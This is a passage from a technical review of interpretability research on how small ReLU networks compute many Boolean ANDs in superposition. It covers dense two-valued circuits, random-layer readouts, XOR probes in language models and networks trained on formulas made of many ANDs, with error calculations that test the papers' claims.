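Newgas's reply adds that two-valued weights need not be split evenly between positive and negative. Newgas could not say why an uneven split helps, but guessed that it might favour AND over other functions. A rough calculation suggests a simpler reason. In the worked example, a neuron is active only if all three true inputs have positive weights. If a fraction p of the weights is positive, 12.5% of neurons are active on a given input at p = 0.5, compared with 42% at p = 0.75. More active neurons make the estimate steadier when the AND is true, but a larger p also leaves fewer neurons in class C. With the three kinds of pairs weighted equally, the expected squared error is lowest at about p =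 0.64, where it is 16% lower than at p = 0.5. This value lies between the two that Newgas mentions, though the calculation assumes a readout that averages each class.

### No dedicated neurons, even with enough room

Newgas found no sign of the dedicated-neuron solution at d = 4,950, where it fits and would make no errors. The paper also charts the weights at d = 5,000 and d = 10,000, and the larger network has about two neurons for every pair. The extra neurons became part of the same dense circuit, where they reduce the error by giving each class more neurons to average over.

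Superposition is usually explained by a shortage of neurons, which forces them to share work. A shortage can't explain the sharing at d = 10,000, where the network has more neurons than ANDs. By that measure the network isn't even a superposed solution, although it appears to work in the same way as the network with 1,000 neurons.

It also means training did not reach the lowest possible prediction error. Newgas suspects that weight decay makes the dense circuit preferable despite its noise. The networks with 5,000 or more neurons are therefore better evidence of which solution training favors, because narrower networks have too few neurons to dedicate one to each AND.

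### How much the experiment supports

The evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from looking at the weights. Newgas compared the learned readout with A + C − B1 − B2 on charts, but did not report replacing the trained weights with the formula and measuring the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran such a test on their own network. They rebuilt it from its codes and three numbers, and the rebuilt version's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. A similar test would be easy to run here and would show how much of the performance the four classes account for.

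The result also comes from a single author and one family of toy tasks. Newgas did not fully sweep sparsity and width, and the paper does not explain why training settles on its particular values of u, l and p. When about ten or more inputs were true, some networks learned other solutions.

Two features of the setup probably make the dense circuit easier to learn than it would be inside a larger model. First, every input has its own coordinate, so the first layer doesn't have to separate overlapping inputs before computing with them. Second, every AND has its own readout weight for each neuron. The circuit needs these separate weights because a neuron's readout weight depends on its class, which changes from pair to pair. A following layer with only 1,000 neurons could not read all 4,950 ANDs separately in this way.

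Newgas's experiments also give every pair the same importance. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* predicts that if only some pairs mattered, a network would still use all its neurons for every AND, because using them all would average out the most noise. It also suggests that two unrelated sets of ANDs might end up in one dense circuit. Newgas did not test this, and it may not hold, because shared codes become an option once each input has only a few partners.

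## What a random hidden layer already makes readable

A hidden layer of random weights already allows an accurate readout for every AND, so finding one after training does not show that training built anything in that layer. Hänni and colleagues prove this for weights drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, with every bias set to zero. With overwhelming probability, one fixed linear readout gives every pairwise AND on sparse inputs to within ε, provided the width d is about 1/ε², up to powers of log m. The error therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The width of their hand-built network of random subsets depends on ε in the same way.

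### Reading an AND from the signs of random weights

This is the dense construction that resembles Newgas's circuit. Its readout for v₁ AND v₂ gives a neuron a positive coefficient if the neuron's weights on the two inputs have the same sign, and a negative coefficient otherwise.

If v₁ is false, a neuron's value doesn't depend on its weight on v₁, so the sign of that weight is random and independent of the value. Each value is then as likely to be added as subtracted, and the total averages zero. The same is true if v₂ is false.

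When both inputs are true, the ReLU creates a difference in average output between neurons whose weights on the two inputs have matching signs and neurons whose weights have differing signs. If the weights are exactly +1 or −1 and no other inputs are true, neurons with matching signs receive 2 or −2, which the ReLU turns into 2 or 0, for an average of 1. Neurons with differing signs receive 0 and output 0. Without the ReLU, both groups would average 0, leaving no difference for the readout to detect.

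The gap is smaller when the weights are normally distributed and exactly three inputs are true. The table gives the average neuron value in this case, for weights with a standard deviation of 1.

| Neuron's weights on v₁ and v₂ | Neither true | One true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs match | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Signs differ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Difference, times 2.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

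These are averages over infinitely many neurons, and the values from a finite layer vary around them. A random layer makes the ANDs readable, but it needs many neurons to do so accurately. With 1,000 neurons, the typical error on a false AND is about 0.19, not much better than the ¼ error of the linear formula ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ¼. With 10,000 neurons, it is about 0.06.

The factor of 2.97 is right only when three inputs are true. If only v₁ and v₂ are true, the gap between the groups is wider and the same readout returns 1.39 instead of 1. In their detailed proof, Hänni and colleagues therefore assume that all input vectors have about the same length, which here means about the same number of true values. When the lengths differ more, they first add two layers to equalise them. Newgas's default data meet the assumption.

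The result also holds when inputs share dimensions. For a fixed number of true inputs, m can be any fixed power of d, and the error still shrinks roughly as 1/√d. A dense random neuron avoids the build-up of estimation errors that limits random subsets because it takes a random weighted sum of the whole activation vector, and only the active inputs contribute to that vector.

### Freezing the first layer

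An experiment preceded the proof in Hänni and colleagues' paper, which grew out of the forum post *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. An author comment on the post describes this early control. The researchers trained networks with 100 inputs and 100 neurons to compute all pairwise ANDs, and others to compute all pairwise XORs. They then gave the first layer fresh random weights and biases, froze it and trained only the readout. The errors were "comparably small" in both cases.

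They called this weak evidence because they had not decided how small an error should count as success. For AND, most of the errors they plotted were below ¼, but the linear formula already achieves ¼. The XOR result is stronger evidence that the random ReLUs contributed, because every linear function of the raw inputs misses XOR by at least ½ on some input.

Newgas saw a similar readout pattern in a frozen layer of 10,000 neurons with uniformly distributed random weights. Training the first layer too improved the loss only "by a constant factor". Newgas charts the improvement but gives no number for it in the text.

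A rough calculation suggests that a random layer's error is a little over twice the learned layer's. The calculation gives the random layer normally distributed weights and zero biases, and the learned layer Newgas's representative two-valued weights. It assumes a readout that averages each of the four neuron classes, and it weights the three kinds of pairs equally, as Newgas's loss does. Both errors shrink as 1/√d, so the ratio is the same at every width, and a random layer would need about five times as many neurons to match the learned one. A trained readout can do better than class averages, so the measured ratio may well differ.

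Training the first layer saves a useful four fifths of the neurons, but the network can achieve most of its performance on this task with an untrained first layer. Newgas acknowledges this and suggests that the whole paper can instead be read as showing that a linear readout can recover any Boolean circuit, with some error, from a layer that stores sparse Boolean features in sufficiently random directions. Newgas also doubts that such clean two-valued weights would appear outside toy models.

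Ordinary training sometimes reproduces the control. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were true, and especially when there were no more neurons than inputs, training left the input weights of some of Newgas's networks at their initial values and changed only the readout. If such a network reached a low enough error, it would count as a superposed solution under the definition used here, even though gradient descent had found only its readout.

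### Why XOR is readable too

The sign argument extends beyond AND. A random layer also allows a readout of each single input, and XOR equals v₁ + v₂ − 2(v₁ AND v₂), so a linear combination of the three readouts gives XOR.

Marks (2024) raised this question for language models in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, which reported an observation that Marks had expected to disprove. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, true and false statements about the locations of cities. Each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". The model has no obvious reason to compute the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not", which is true when exactly one of the two holds. Yet a linear probe, a linear readout fitted afterwards to the activations of one layer, classified this XOR almost perfectly on held-out statements.

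If that is true in general, probes may generalise poorly. Suppose someone trains a probe for v₁ on data in which v₂ is always false. On those data, v₁ and v₁ XOR v₂ are identical, but they have opposite values whenever v₂ is true. A probe that relied equally on both would drop to chance on new data with v₂ true. In practice, probes often generalise considerably better than that.

Newgas's explanation is that both functions are readable, but XOR needs larger readout weights. Newgas's formulas for the dense circuit give XOR a sum of squared readout weights about 12 times that of a single input such as v₁. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it should favour v₁ over XOR.

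Marks's data fit this account. The two simple properties lay along the first and third principal components, two of the directions in which the activations vary most. The XOR began to show only from about the sixth, and a property that changes the activations so little needs large weights to read.

Random weights may not explain why the XOR is there. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem could account for Marks's finding, but Marks had already run a relevant control. After shuffling the weights inside each of the model's parameter matrices, Marks could still read the two simple properties, but the XOR probe was no more than 75% accurate. A probe for "at least one is true" (OR) would achieve the same accuracy, because OR and XOR agree in three of the four cases.

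This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that only a few inputs are active. As more inputs feed a neuron, each pair has less influence on whether the ReLU activates, and the AND signal weakens. One commenter on Marks's post passed vectors of +1s and −1s, in which every input is active, through ten random ReLU layers and found no readable XORs. XORs became readable when each vector consisted of many copies of a shorter one, which meant fewer independent inputs. The theorem's readout is also built with full knowledge of the weights, whereas Marks had to fit 5,120 probe weights using about 2,400 statements, so the probe could have missed a faint signal.

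Marks tentatively favoured a different kind of accident as the explanation. A trained model computes many useful features, and some of them may correlate slightly with combinations of the two properties. A probe could combine these features to predict the XOR accurately, even though nothing in training rewarded computing it.

The observation may also be less general than the post's title suggests. Another commenter, using a different model and product reviews, got above 90% accuracy on each of two properties but no more than 75% on their XOR. A third commenter tested Pythia-70m, a far smaller language model, and found that the XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training.

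### Telling a learned circuit from a readable accident

Whether training shaped the hidden layer to compute the ANDs is a separate question from whether anything downstream uses them. Both questions are open in a language model, but only the first is open in the toy network, because the readout is the network's output.

Answering the first question requires at least comparing the trained network's loss with that of the frozen-layer network. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which are used to split a layer's activations into features. Autoencoders whose feature directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Without that comparison, the fully trained autoencoders' scores would look like evidence of learning.

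The size of the gap depends on the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a random network had about 56 times the loss of their trained ReLU network. Their loss is the fourth power of the error, so this corresponds to only about 2.7 times the error, which is much less decisive relative to Newgas's constant factor than the loss ratio suggests. Their comparison is stronger because the random network also did worse than a simple alternative, computing half the functions and ignoring the rest, which had 28 times the trained loss.

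Accuracy is a worse measure than loss. In the model of Li and colleagues, where a separate threshold on a weighted sum decides each AND, a random *linear* encoding of the inputs is enough, without any hidden neurons. If s grows much more slowly than m, the encoding needs between 2 and 16 times s·log m dimensions, depending on the choice of threshold and on whether the expected number of errors must go to zero or only the probability of any error. An accurate AND probe may therefore detect nothing more than the inputs themselves. XOR is a stricter test because no single threshold on a weighted sum of two inputs can compute it, but a random ReLU layer can still pass.

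Structure in the weights is better evidence that training changed the first layer. Random initial weights do not fall into two tight clusters, so training must have produced the clusters Newgas found. However, which of the two values each weight takes still looks random. The first layer may therefore have learned a better distribution of weights but no particular wiring between inputs and neurons. One could test this by randomly redrawing every neuron's weights from the same two values, freezing them and retraining the readout. If the loss stayed the same, the particular assignment training found would not matter.

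Answering the second question requires intervening on the running network, because the loss and weights are not enough. If a later layer uses v₁ AND v₂, then changing the activations along that AND's direction should change the outputs that depend on it and have little effect on the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a similar intervention on their toy network. They moved one function's activation values onto another's neurons, and every time the output matched the function whose neurons received the values.

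Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale. Successful decoding reaches only the second step, causal use is the fifth, and the sixth requires an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of interventions it was not fitted to. Marks's XOR probes reach the second step, but they could succeed even if no later layer used the XOR.

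## How error changes with sparsity and width

Newgas estimated how fast the noise in a readout grows with the number of true inputs, s, and shrinks with width, d. In this estimate, the variance of a readout is proportional to s²/d for the dense two-valued circuit and to s/(√d · log²m) for the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues proposed. The dense circuit therefore has the lower variance when d is large enough, which Newgas used to explain why training finds it instead of the random subsets.

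At the size Newgas mostly trained, however, the estimated error is lower for random subsets than for the dense circuit. The dense circuit actually has the lower error at that size, because of a factor the estimate leaves out.

### Deriving the estimate

Consider one neuron and the pair v₁, v₂. The other true inputs add an interference term X to the neuron's weighted sum. Each contributes the positive weight u with probability p or the negative weight l otherwise. If s other inputs are true, X equals s·l plus (u − l) times a binomial count, so

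Var(X) = (u − l)² · s · p(1 − p)

The first approximation is that the formula counts all s true inputs, including any that belong to the pair itself. When s = 3 and both inputs of the pair are true, only one other true input is left, so the formula gives three times the correct variance.

The neuron then applies the ReLU, which multiplies the variance by a factor β. This factor varies, although Newgas assumes it is the same constant for both designs. At the default size, when neither input of the pair is true, β is about 0.43 for the dense circuit with Newgas's example weights and 0.84 for random subsets with the p that Hänni and colleagues prescribe.

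Next comes the averaging. Newgas treats the neurons' noise as independent, so averaging over n neurons divides the variance by n. The random-subset readout averages the p²d neurons that read both inputs, with u = 1 and l = 0:

variance (random subsets) = β · s(1 − p) / (pd)

The dense readout adds and subtracts four classes of neurons, giving each class a total weight of about 4√s. The √s is there because a neuron helps to reveal the AND only if its weighted sum is close to the point where the ReLU switches on. With more true inputs, the sums spread out in proportion to √s, fewer neurons are near that point, and the readout has to amplify a weaker signal. Hänni and colleagues have the same factor of √s in their readout for random weights. Newgas's formula for the dense circuit simplifies to

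variance (dense) = 16β(u − l)² · s² / (p(1 − p)d)

One factor of s comes from the interference and the other from the amplification. The 4 in the formula is too large at s = 3. There the formula gives a total weight of 6.9 per class, but the example weights need only about 4, so the formula overstates the variance threefold.

Finally, Newgas substitutes the two values of p. It is a constant for the dense circuit, which leaves s²/d. For random subsets it is log²m/√d, which gives s/(√d · log²m) once p is small. The dense circuit should therefore have the lower variance when

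s < √d / log²m

Newgas states that the argument rests on several approximations without rigorous proof.

### The estimate fails at the trained size

For m = 100 and d = 1,000, log²m is 21.2 with natural logarithms and √d is 31.6. The "sparse" recipe then connects each neuron to 67% of the inputs, and the right-hand side of the condition is 1.5. Newgas used s = 3, so random subsets should have had the lower variance by this criterion.

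The other widths don't fit the condition well either:

| Width | p for random subsets | √d / log²m | Is s = 3 below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7 (impossible) | 0.2 | no |
| 200 | 1.5 (impossible) | 0.7 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.5 | no |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 2.1 | no |
| 5,000 | 0.30 | 3.3 | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 4.7 | yes |

The condition holds only above about 4,000 neurons, but Newgas found the same dense design below and above that width. At the two smallest widths, the recipe gives a probability above 1, so there is no random-subset network to compare with.

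Keeping the constants weakens the explanation further. At the default size, Newgas's formulas give a variance of 0.094β for the dense circuit and 0.0015β for random subsets, a ratio of 64. Correcting β and the total readout weight reduces the ratio to about 11. Under the uncorrected formulas, the dense circuit would need about 470,000 neurons, almost a hundred per AND, to have the lower variance.

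### The missing term is the average error

Interference also raises the average of the random-subset estimate, and variance does not measure this shift. In the default setting with p = 0.67, the estimate of v₁ AND v₂ averages 1.05 when neither input is true, 1.34 when one is and 1.67 when both are.

Rescaling the estimate and subtracting a constant would not help much. The two steps, 0.29 and 0.33, are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to a linear function of v₁ + v₂. Its variance is low partly because it contains little information about the AND. Such a readout would do only slightly better than the best linear formula on the raw inputs.

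When one input of the pair is true, the average error is (s − 1)p, and its square is (s − 1)² · log⁴m/d. For m = 100 and s = 3, this square exceeds the variance until d reaches about 360 million. At any practical width, then, the squared error of the random-subset recipe falls as 1/d, as the dense circuit's does, but it is much larger than the dense circuit's because of the factor log⁴m, which is about 450 here.

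The comparison is fairer when p is chosen to suit the network's size. With p = 0.1 and 1,000 neurons, the random-subset network has a root mean square error of about 0.17, weighting pairs with two, one and no true inputs equally. The dense circuit with Newgas's example weights has an error of about 0.07. As Newgas claimed, the dense circuit is more accurate at this size, mainly because its average error on false ANDs is zero.

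The dense circuit's advantage also holds more generally than Newgas's condition suggests. A smaller p reduces the average error of random subsets, whose square is about s²p², but increases the variance, which is about s/(pd). Their sum is smallest when p is proportional to 1/(sd)^(1/3), which gives a squared error proportional to (s²/d)^(2/3). The dense circuit's squared error is proportional to s²/d. Ignoring constants, the dense circuit therefore has the smaller error whenever s²/d is small, which is whenever it is accurate, and this condition does not depend on log m. This calculation assumes that the layer is wide enough for every pair to share several neurons.

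### Is s²/d the right growth rate?

Other results support this. In an appendix, Hänni and colleagues give a more elaborate construction whose error is of order s/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its squared error is of order s²/d. By comparison, they find an error of order √(s/d) for a layer that only cleans up stored features. The ANDs are noisier because s true inputs make about s²/2 ANDs true at once.

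Their theorem for random weights appears to conflict with Newgas's result, since it includes an error term of only √(s/d). But the proof seems to omit a factor of √s. The noise in the sum over neurons is of order √(sd) and the signal is of order d/√s, so the ratio of noise to signal is s/√d, which agrees with Newgas. The missing factor makes no difference when s is fixed, as it is in the main text of their paper.

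Worst-case guarantees require a large width even without any ANDs. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as s² to recover s active features within a fixed error every time.

A direct calculation for the dense circuit also gives a mean squared error that grows about as s². Suppose that a neuron is active only if all s true inputs have positive weights on it, as in the worked example with three inputs. Suppose also that p takes its best value for each s and that the readout averages each class of neurons. The mean squared error over the three kinds of pairs is then about 4.8/d for s = 3 and 52/d for s = 10. The ratio is about 11, which matches (10/3)². The table gives the corresponding root mean square errors.

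| Width | Three true inputs | Ten true inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

A trained readout can do better than these figures, because it can also adjust the weights within each class and shrink outputs that are too noisy.

### What Newgas measured

Newgas plotted the loss for widths from 20 to 10,000 neurons, and the narrower networks were noisier. The paper doesn't test whether the measured loss follows the variance formula, so the 1/d part of the estimate rests on theory.

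Newgas also says the networks can solve the task at "extremely low" widths. That is doubtful at d = 20 if solving the task means getting each AND roughly right. The calculated error at that width is 0.49, about as large as the margin for rounding. Even a linear formula achieves an error of ¼, and the calculated error falls below that only at about 76 neurons. With 20 neurons and p = 0.75, more than a quarter of the pairs would also have no neuron with negative weights on both inputs, so their readout would lack one of its four classes. Training may well reduce the loss considerably at this width without making individual outputs reliable.

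Newgas separately scored how closely the weights matched the two-valued pattern over a range of s and d, and concluded that the circuit appears "at reasonable values of sparsity". A high score shows that the weights form two groups, but a narrow network can have such weights and still produce outputs too noisy to use.

### The breakdown at about ten true inputs

Once about ten of the 100 inputs were true, some networks stopped learning the dense circuit. Apart from those that kept their first layer near its initial values, some learned an additive solution, which Newgas describes as roughly

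z = 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ)

Newgas does not say where the 0.4 comes from, but it follows from the loss. Let the output be a(vᵢ + vⱼ). The error is 0 when neither input is true, a when one is, and 2a − 1 when both are. Since the loss weights the three cases equally, training should minimise

a² + (2a − 1)²

The derivative, 2a + 4(2a − 1), is zero at a = 0.4. Without the reweighting, every pair would count equally and the best coefficient at s = 10 would be about 0.08, because only 45 of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs true, while 900 have only one true.

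With equal weighting, adding a constant term changes the best linear formula to ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ⅙ and lowers its squared error by 17%.

| Output | Error, neither true | Error, one true | Error, both true | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.333 |
| 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.067 |
| ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ¼ | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.063 |
| ½(vᵢ + vⱼ) − ⅙ | −0.17 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.056 |

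Newgas's readout has a constant for every output, so the network could have used the last formula, and it is unclear why it apparently didn't. One possibility is that 0.4 is a reduced version of ½. The additive solution appeared mostly in narrow layers, and a layer with fewer neurons than inputs cannot pass all of them on accurately. Shi and colleagues give the general limit for linear encodings: if m unrelated features with equal variance pass through d dimensions, a linear readout misses at least a fraction 1 − d/m of the total variance. With such losses, a smaller coefficient works best. If this explains the 0.4, the coefficient should fall as the layer gets narrower, whereas if the network is not using a constant term, the coefficient should stay at 0.4 as long as the layer has room for every input.

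The additive network also reaches perfect accuracy without any ANDs in its hidden layer. Its output is always 0, 0.4 or 0.8, so rounding at ½ always gives the right answer.

The change at s = 10 roughly matches the error calculation. With 1,000 neurons and ten true inputs, the dense circuit has a root mean square error of 0.23, compared with 0.26 for the additive formula without a constant and 0.24 with the best constant. With 100 neurons, the dense circuit's error is 0.72, so the additive solution is far better. The dense circuit and the formula 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ) have equal loss when s is about 0.35√d, which is 11 for d = 1,000 and 3.5 for d = 100. A trained readout would probably raise these values of s somewhat.

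This suggests that the dense circuit disappears at the threshold because its noise starts to cause more error than not computing the ANDs at all. If so, the threshold should rise roughly as √d rather than stay at a fixed number of true inputs. A grid of runs over s and d would test this.

### Half of the inputs true

Newgas also shows a network with 100 neurons and s = 50, where sparsity no longer helps. About a quarter of the pairs have both inputs true, a quarter have neither, and half have exactly one. The calculated error of the dense circuit is above 3, several times the difference between true and false.

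Newgas plots this network's neurons by their weights on two inputs. The weights are spread more evenly than in the dense circuit, and the class of neurons with negative weights on both inputs is missing. The dense circuit needs those neurons for its cancellation, but an additive readout does not. The plot therefore fits an additive solution, although Newgas does not identify the circuit.

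## Networks trained on formulas made of many ANDs

In Newgas's task, every input belongs to 99 pairs, which is too many for Adler and Shavit's shared codes to be useful. Adler and colleagues trained networks on formulas in which an input can be paired with far fewer others. Each network's single output should be true if at least one of a chosen list of ANDs is true. Such an OR of ANDs is called a formula in disjunctive normal form.

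Shared codes appeared in these networks, but errors began once the formula had about as many ANDs as the network had neurons. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for shared codes than for superposed solutions.

### Eight ANDs on sixteen neurons

The first example has 16 inputs, numbered v₀ to v₁₅, 16 hidden neurons and this formula:

(v₃ AND v₁₁) OR (v₉ AND v₁₃) OR (v₂ AND v₆) OR (v₀ AND v₄) OR (v₅ AND v₁₂) OR (v₇ AND v₁₅) OR (v₈ AND v₁₀) OR (v₁ AND v₁₄)

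Each input appears exactly once. According to Red Hat's *how neural networks might actually think* (2025), a plain-language account by the same three researchers, they generated 30,000 random inputs with two to six true values each and trained for 2,000 epochs with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes/no answers.

If inputs with two, three, four, five and six true values were equally common, the formula would be true on about 40% of inputs. A network that always answered "false" would then be right 60% of the time, compared with 99.94% on the universal-AND task, so accuracy is more informative here. There are 14,876 possible inputs with two to six true values, and the training set probably contained about two thirds of them, but the network's 289 weights and biases are far too few to memorise the answers.

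The raw input weights look like noise. The researchers found the structure by placing the columns of paired inputs side by side and keeping only the neurons with a positive readout weight. In every one of these neurons, the two inputs of a pair have almost the same weight. The neurons where that weight is positive form the pair's code. For three of the pairs, the codes are:

- v₃ AND v₁₁: neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15
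- v₉ AND v₁₃: neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14
- v₅ AND v₁₂: neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15

All of these neurons have clearly negative biases, so one true input is not enough to activate them. The table shows which neurons should fire when exactly two inputs are true. Red Hat gives the first and third rows, and the others follow from the codes.

| True inputs | Formula | Neurons that fire | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
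| v₃, v₁₁ | true | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 6 |
| v₉, v₁₃ | true | 0, 6, 8, 14 | 4 |
| v₃, v₄ | false | 0, 4 | 2 |
| v₃, v₉ | false | 0, 6 | 2 |
| v₃, v₅ | false | 6, 10, 15 | 3 |

Neuron 4 responds as strongly to v₃ and v₄ as to v₃ and v₁₁. Counting the active neurons works better than relying on one, but the margin is sometimes small. A complete pair activates four neurons in the second row, while an accidental pair activates three in the last row. Six true inputs form 15 pairs that could share a neuron, so false alarms must be common.

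### Neurons that vote "true" and neurons that vote "false"

The remaining neurons help with the false alarms. Their readout weights are negative, so they push the output towards "false" when they are active. The researchers call them negative witnesses, and the neurons in the codes positive witnesses. (Neuron 2 is neither, since it hardly takes part in the computation.)

Neuron 3 is a negative witness with positive weights on v₃ and v₄, which belong to different pairs. When both are true, its strong "false" vote outweighs the mistaken "true" votes of neurons 0 and 4. When v₃ and its partner v₁₁ are both true, the "false" vote is much weaker, because neuron 3 has a negative weight on v₁₁ that roughly cancels its positive weight on v₃.

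A simplified neuron shows why opposite signs suit this job. Each of its weights on a pair is 1 or −1, its bias is ½, and all its other inputs are false.

| Weights on the pair | Neither true | One true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite signs | 0.5 | 1.5 or 0 | 0.5 |

A "false" vote should be strongest when only one input of a pair is true. If both weights are positive, the neuron responds most strongly when both inputs are true, and if both are negative, it never rises above its resting value. If the weights have opposite signs, the neuron responds when only the positively weighted input is true, but not when both are. The network therefore needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the other input alone.

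A true input whose partner is false is only indirect evidence that the formula is false. If only two inputs are true and they aren't partners, no pair is complete, but if six are true, four can lack partners while the other two form a complete pair. The number of true inputs without a partner is s, the number of true inputs, minus twice the number of complete pairs, so it determines whether the formula is true only when s is also known. The positive witnesses provide some of the missing information about s, because more of them tend to activate when more inputs are true.

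The hand-built networks have nothing like this second group. Adler and Shavit's construction removes false alarms with further ReLUs after the averaging step, but a network with a single hidden layer has no such ReLUs. In the trained networks, subtracting contrary evidence in the readout seems to take their place.

### Reading the formula off the weights

Because paired inputs have matching columns, one can recover the formula from the weights without running the network. The test has three steps:

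1. Keep only the neurons with positive readout weights.
2. Correlate every input's column of weights, over those neurons, with every other input's column.
3. Match each input with the one whose column is most similar.

Each matched pair of columns corresponds to one AND, and the positive entries in those columns are its code. Sixteen inputs can be divided into pairs in 2,027,025 ways, so recovering all eight pairs by chance is extremely unlikely.

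The first step matters because paired inputs have the same sign on the positive witnesses but tend to have opposite signs on the negative ones, so a correlation over all the neurons would partly cancel. This is probably also why the unsorted weight matrix looks uninformative.

The matching columns and the negative biases of the positive witnesses agree with Adler and Shavit's construction. But the trained network also has many negative weights, even on the positive witnesses, where the construction would have zeros. These prevent some false alarms, but they can also keep some neurons in a code from firing. For example, if v₃ and v₁₁ are true together with an input that has a large negative weight on neuron 12, neuron 12 may stay off when it should fire.

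The test is harder to apply to formulas that reuse inputs. An input that belongs to eight ANDs has eight sets of partners, and its column cannot match the columns of all of them. Researchers can still look for neurons where all the inputs of one AND have the right signs, but they need to know the formula in advance and have a baseline, since some of those patterns will occur by chance.

### Sharing neurons without needing to

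As in Newgas's widest networks, nothing forced these ANDs to share neurons, since there were two neurons for each AND. A related experiment suggests that sharing neurons unnecessarily can be harmful. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained eight neurons on a formula with eight ANDs of four inputs each, again with no input used twice. The formula was true for half of their examples. They added noise by representing "true" as a number from 3 to 3.5 and "false" as one from 0 to 0.5.

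A perfect network of this size exists. The four inputs of a complete AND add up to at least 12, while three true inputs and one false one add up to at most 11. A neuron that computes

ReLU(sum of its four inputs − 11)

is therefore active only if its AND is true, and eight such neurons cover the formula. Yet the trained network reached only 78.7% accuracy, even though this was a long run of at least 1,000 epochs. Its weights show clear codes for about half of the ANDs and more diffuse patterns for the rest.

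Kong and colleagues then split each neuron into two and divided its input weights between the halves, so the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. After further training, accuracy rose to 99.4% when they had kept the four inputs of each AND together, and to 88.7% when they had divided the weights at random. In both cases, each half could still respond to several ANDs, but to fewer than before.

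They attribute the gain from random splitting to fewer collisions between ANDs. They calculate that halving each neuron's connections makes a given neuron about 256 times less likely to receive all eight inputs of two given ANDs. Splitting also doubles the number of neurons, so the total number of such collisions falls by a factor of about 128.

The same calculation is supposed to show that every AND still has at least one neuron that receives all of its inputs, but this holds only with many more than eight original neurons. With eight, a random split leaves each AND without such a neuron about 43% of the time. The network still improved by ten percentage points, so it must have used neurons that receive only some of an AND's inputs. Fewer collisions may well be the main reason for the gain, but the network also had twice as many ReLUs, and this example alone can't separate the two effects.

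The 78.7% matters more here than the improvement. A network with enough neurons for an exact solution can still share them and make many mistakes as a result. Finding shared neurons in a trained network is therefore not evidence that sharing was the best way to use them.

### When errors begin

Adler and colleagues then varied the size of the problem. They used networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and formulas with between 2 and 64 ANDs of four inputs each. They trained ten networks for each combination.

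With four-input ANDs, a positive witness carries an AND if all four weights are positive, a pattern called 4P. Negative witnesses usually have one positive weight and three negative ones, a pattern called 3N1P. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, a 3N1P neuron receives 1 if only its positively weighted input is true, but −2 if all four inputs are true, so it stays off when the AND is true. It also stays off when any three of the four inputs are true. These near misses are the hardest cases, and the network has to rely mostly on its positive witnesses to reject them.

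Both patterns also occur by chance. If each weight's sign were set by a coin toss, four given weights would all be positive 1/16 of the time, and exactly one would be positive 1/4 of the time. So Adler and colleagues compared the number of codes in each trained network with the number expected from random signs.

Errors started to appear when the number of ANDs roughly reached the number of neurons, at all three widths (16, 32 and 64). One neuron can compute a four-input AND exactly, as ReLU(sum of four inputs − 3). A network with a dedicated neuron for each AND would therefore run out of neurons at about the same point, although the trained networks were not built this way.

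A shortage of weights doesn't explain the limit. Specifying which 64 of the 35,960 possible four-input ANDs are in a formula takes about 670 bits. Even a network with 32 inputs and 16 neurons has 545 weights and biases, so it would need to store only a little over one bit in each. A counting argument like Adler and Shavit's would therefore not rule out suitable weights, though this doesn't prove that they exist.

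The onset also seems to depend on the details of training. Kong and colleagues trained networks on eight ANDs with a learned linear layer in front, which adds no nonlinearity, and found errors well before the neurons ran out:

| Neurons | Neurons per AND | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 70.3% |
| 8 | 1 | 80.2% |
| 16 | 2 | 87.1% |
| 32 | 4 | 91.6% |

With 32 neurons, the network had four for every AND and still got one input in twelve wrong. These runs lasted only 50 epochs, and a quarter of the examples were near misses, in which the generator completed an AND and then switched off one of its inputs. The finding that errors start exactly at one AND per neuron therefore seems specific to a particular setup, not a general law.

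### The packing limit

Adler and colleagues explain the onset by a lack of room for codes in the weight matrix. Suppose half of the d neurons are positive witnesses, and half of the m weights on each are positive. That gives

d/2 × m/2 = dm/4

positive weights in total. One occurrence of the 4P pattern uses four of them, so there is room for dm/16 occurrences. Divided among k ANDs, the average code can have at most

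dm/(16k)

neurons. Random signs would give each AND d/2 × 1/16 = d/32 neurons, whatever the value of k. For the 32 inputs in the scaling study, the limit becomes 2d/k:

| Neurons | Limit, k = 16 | Limit, k = 32 | Limit, k = 64 | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

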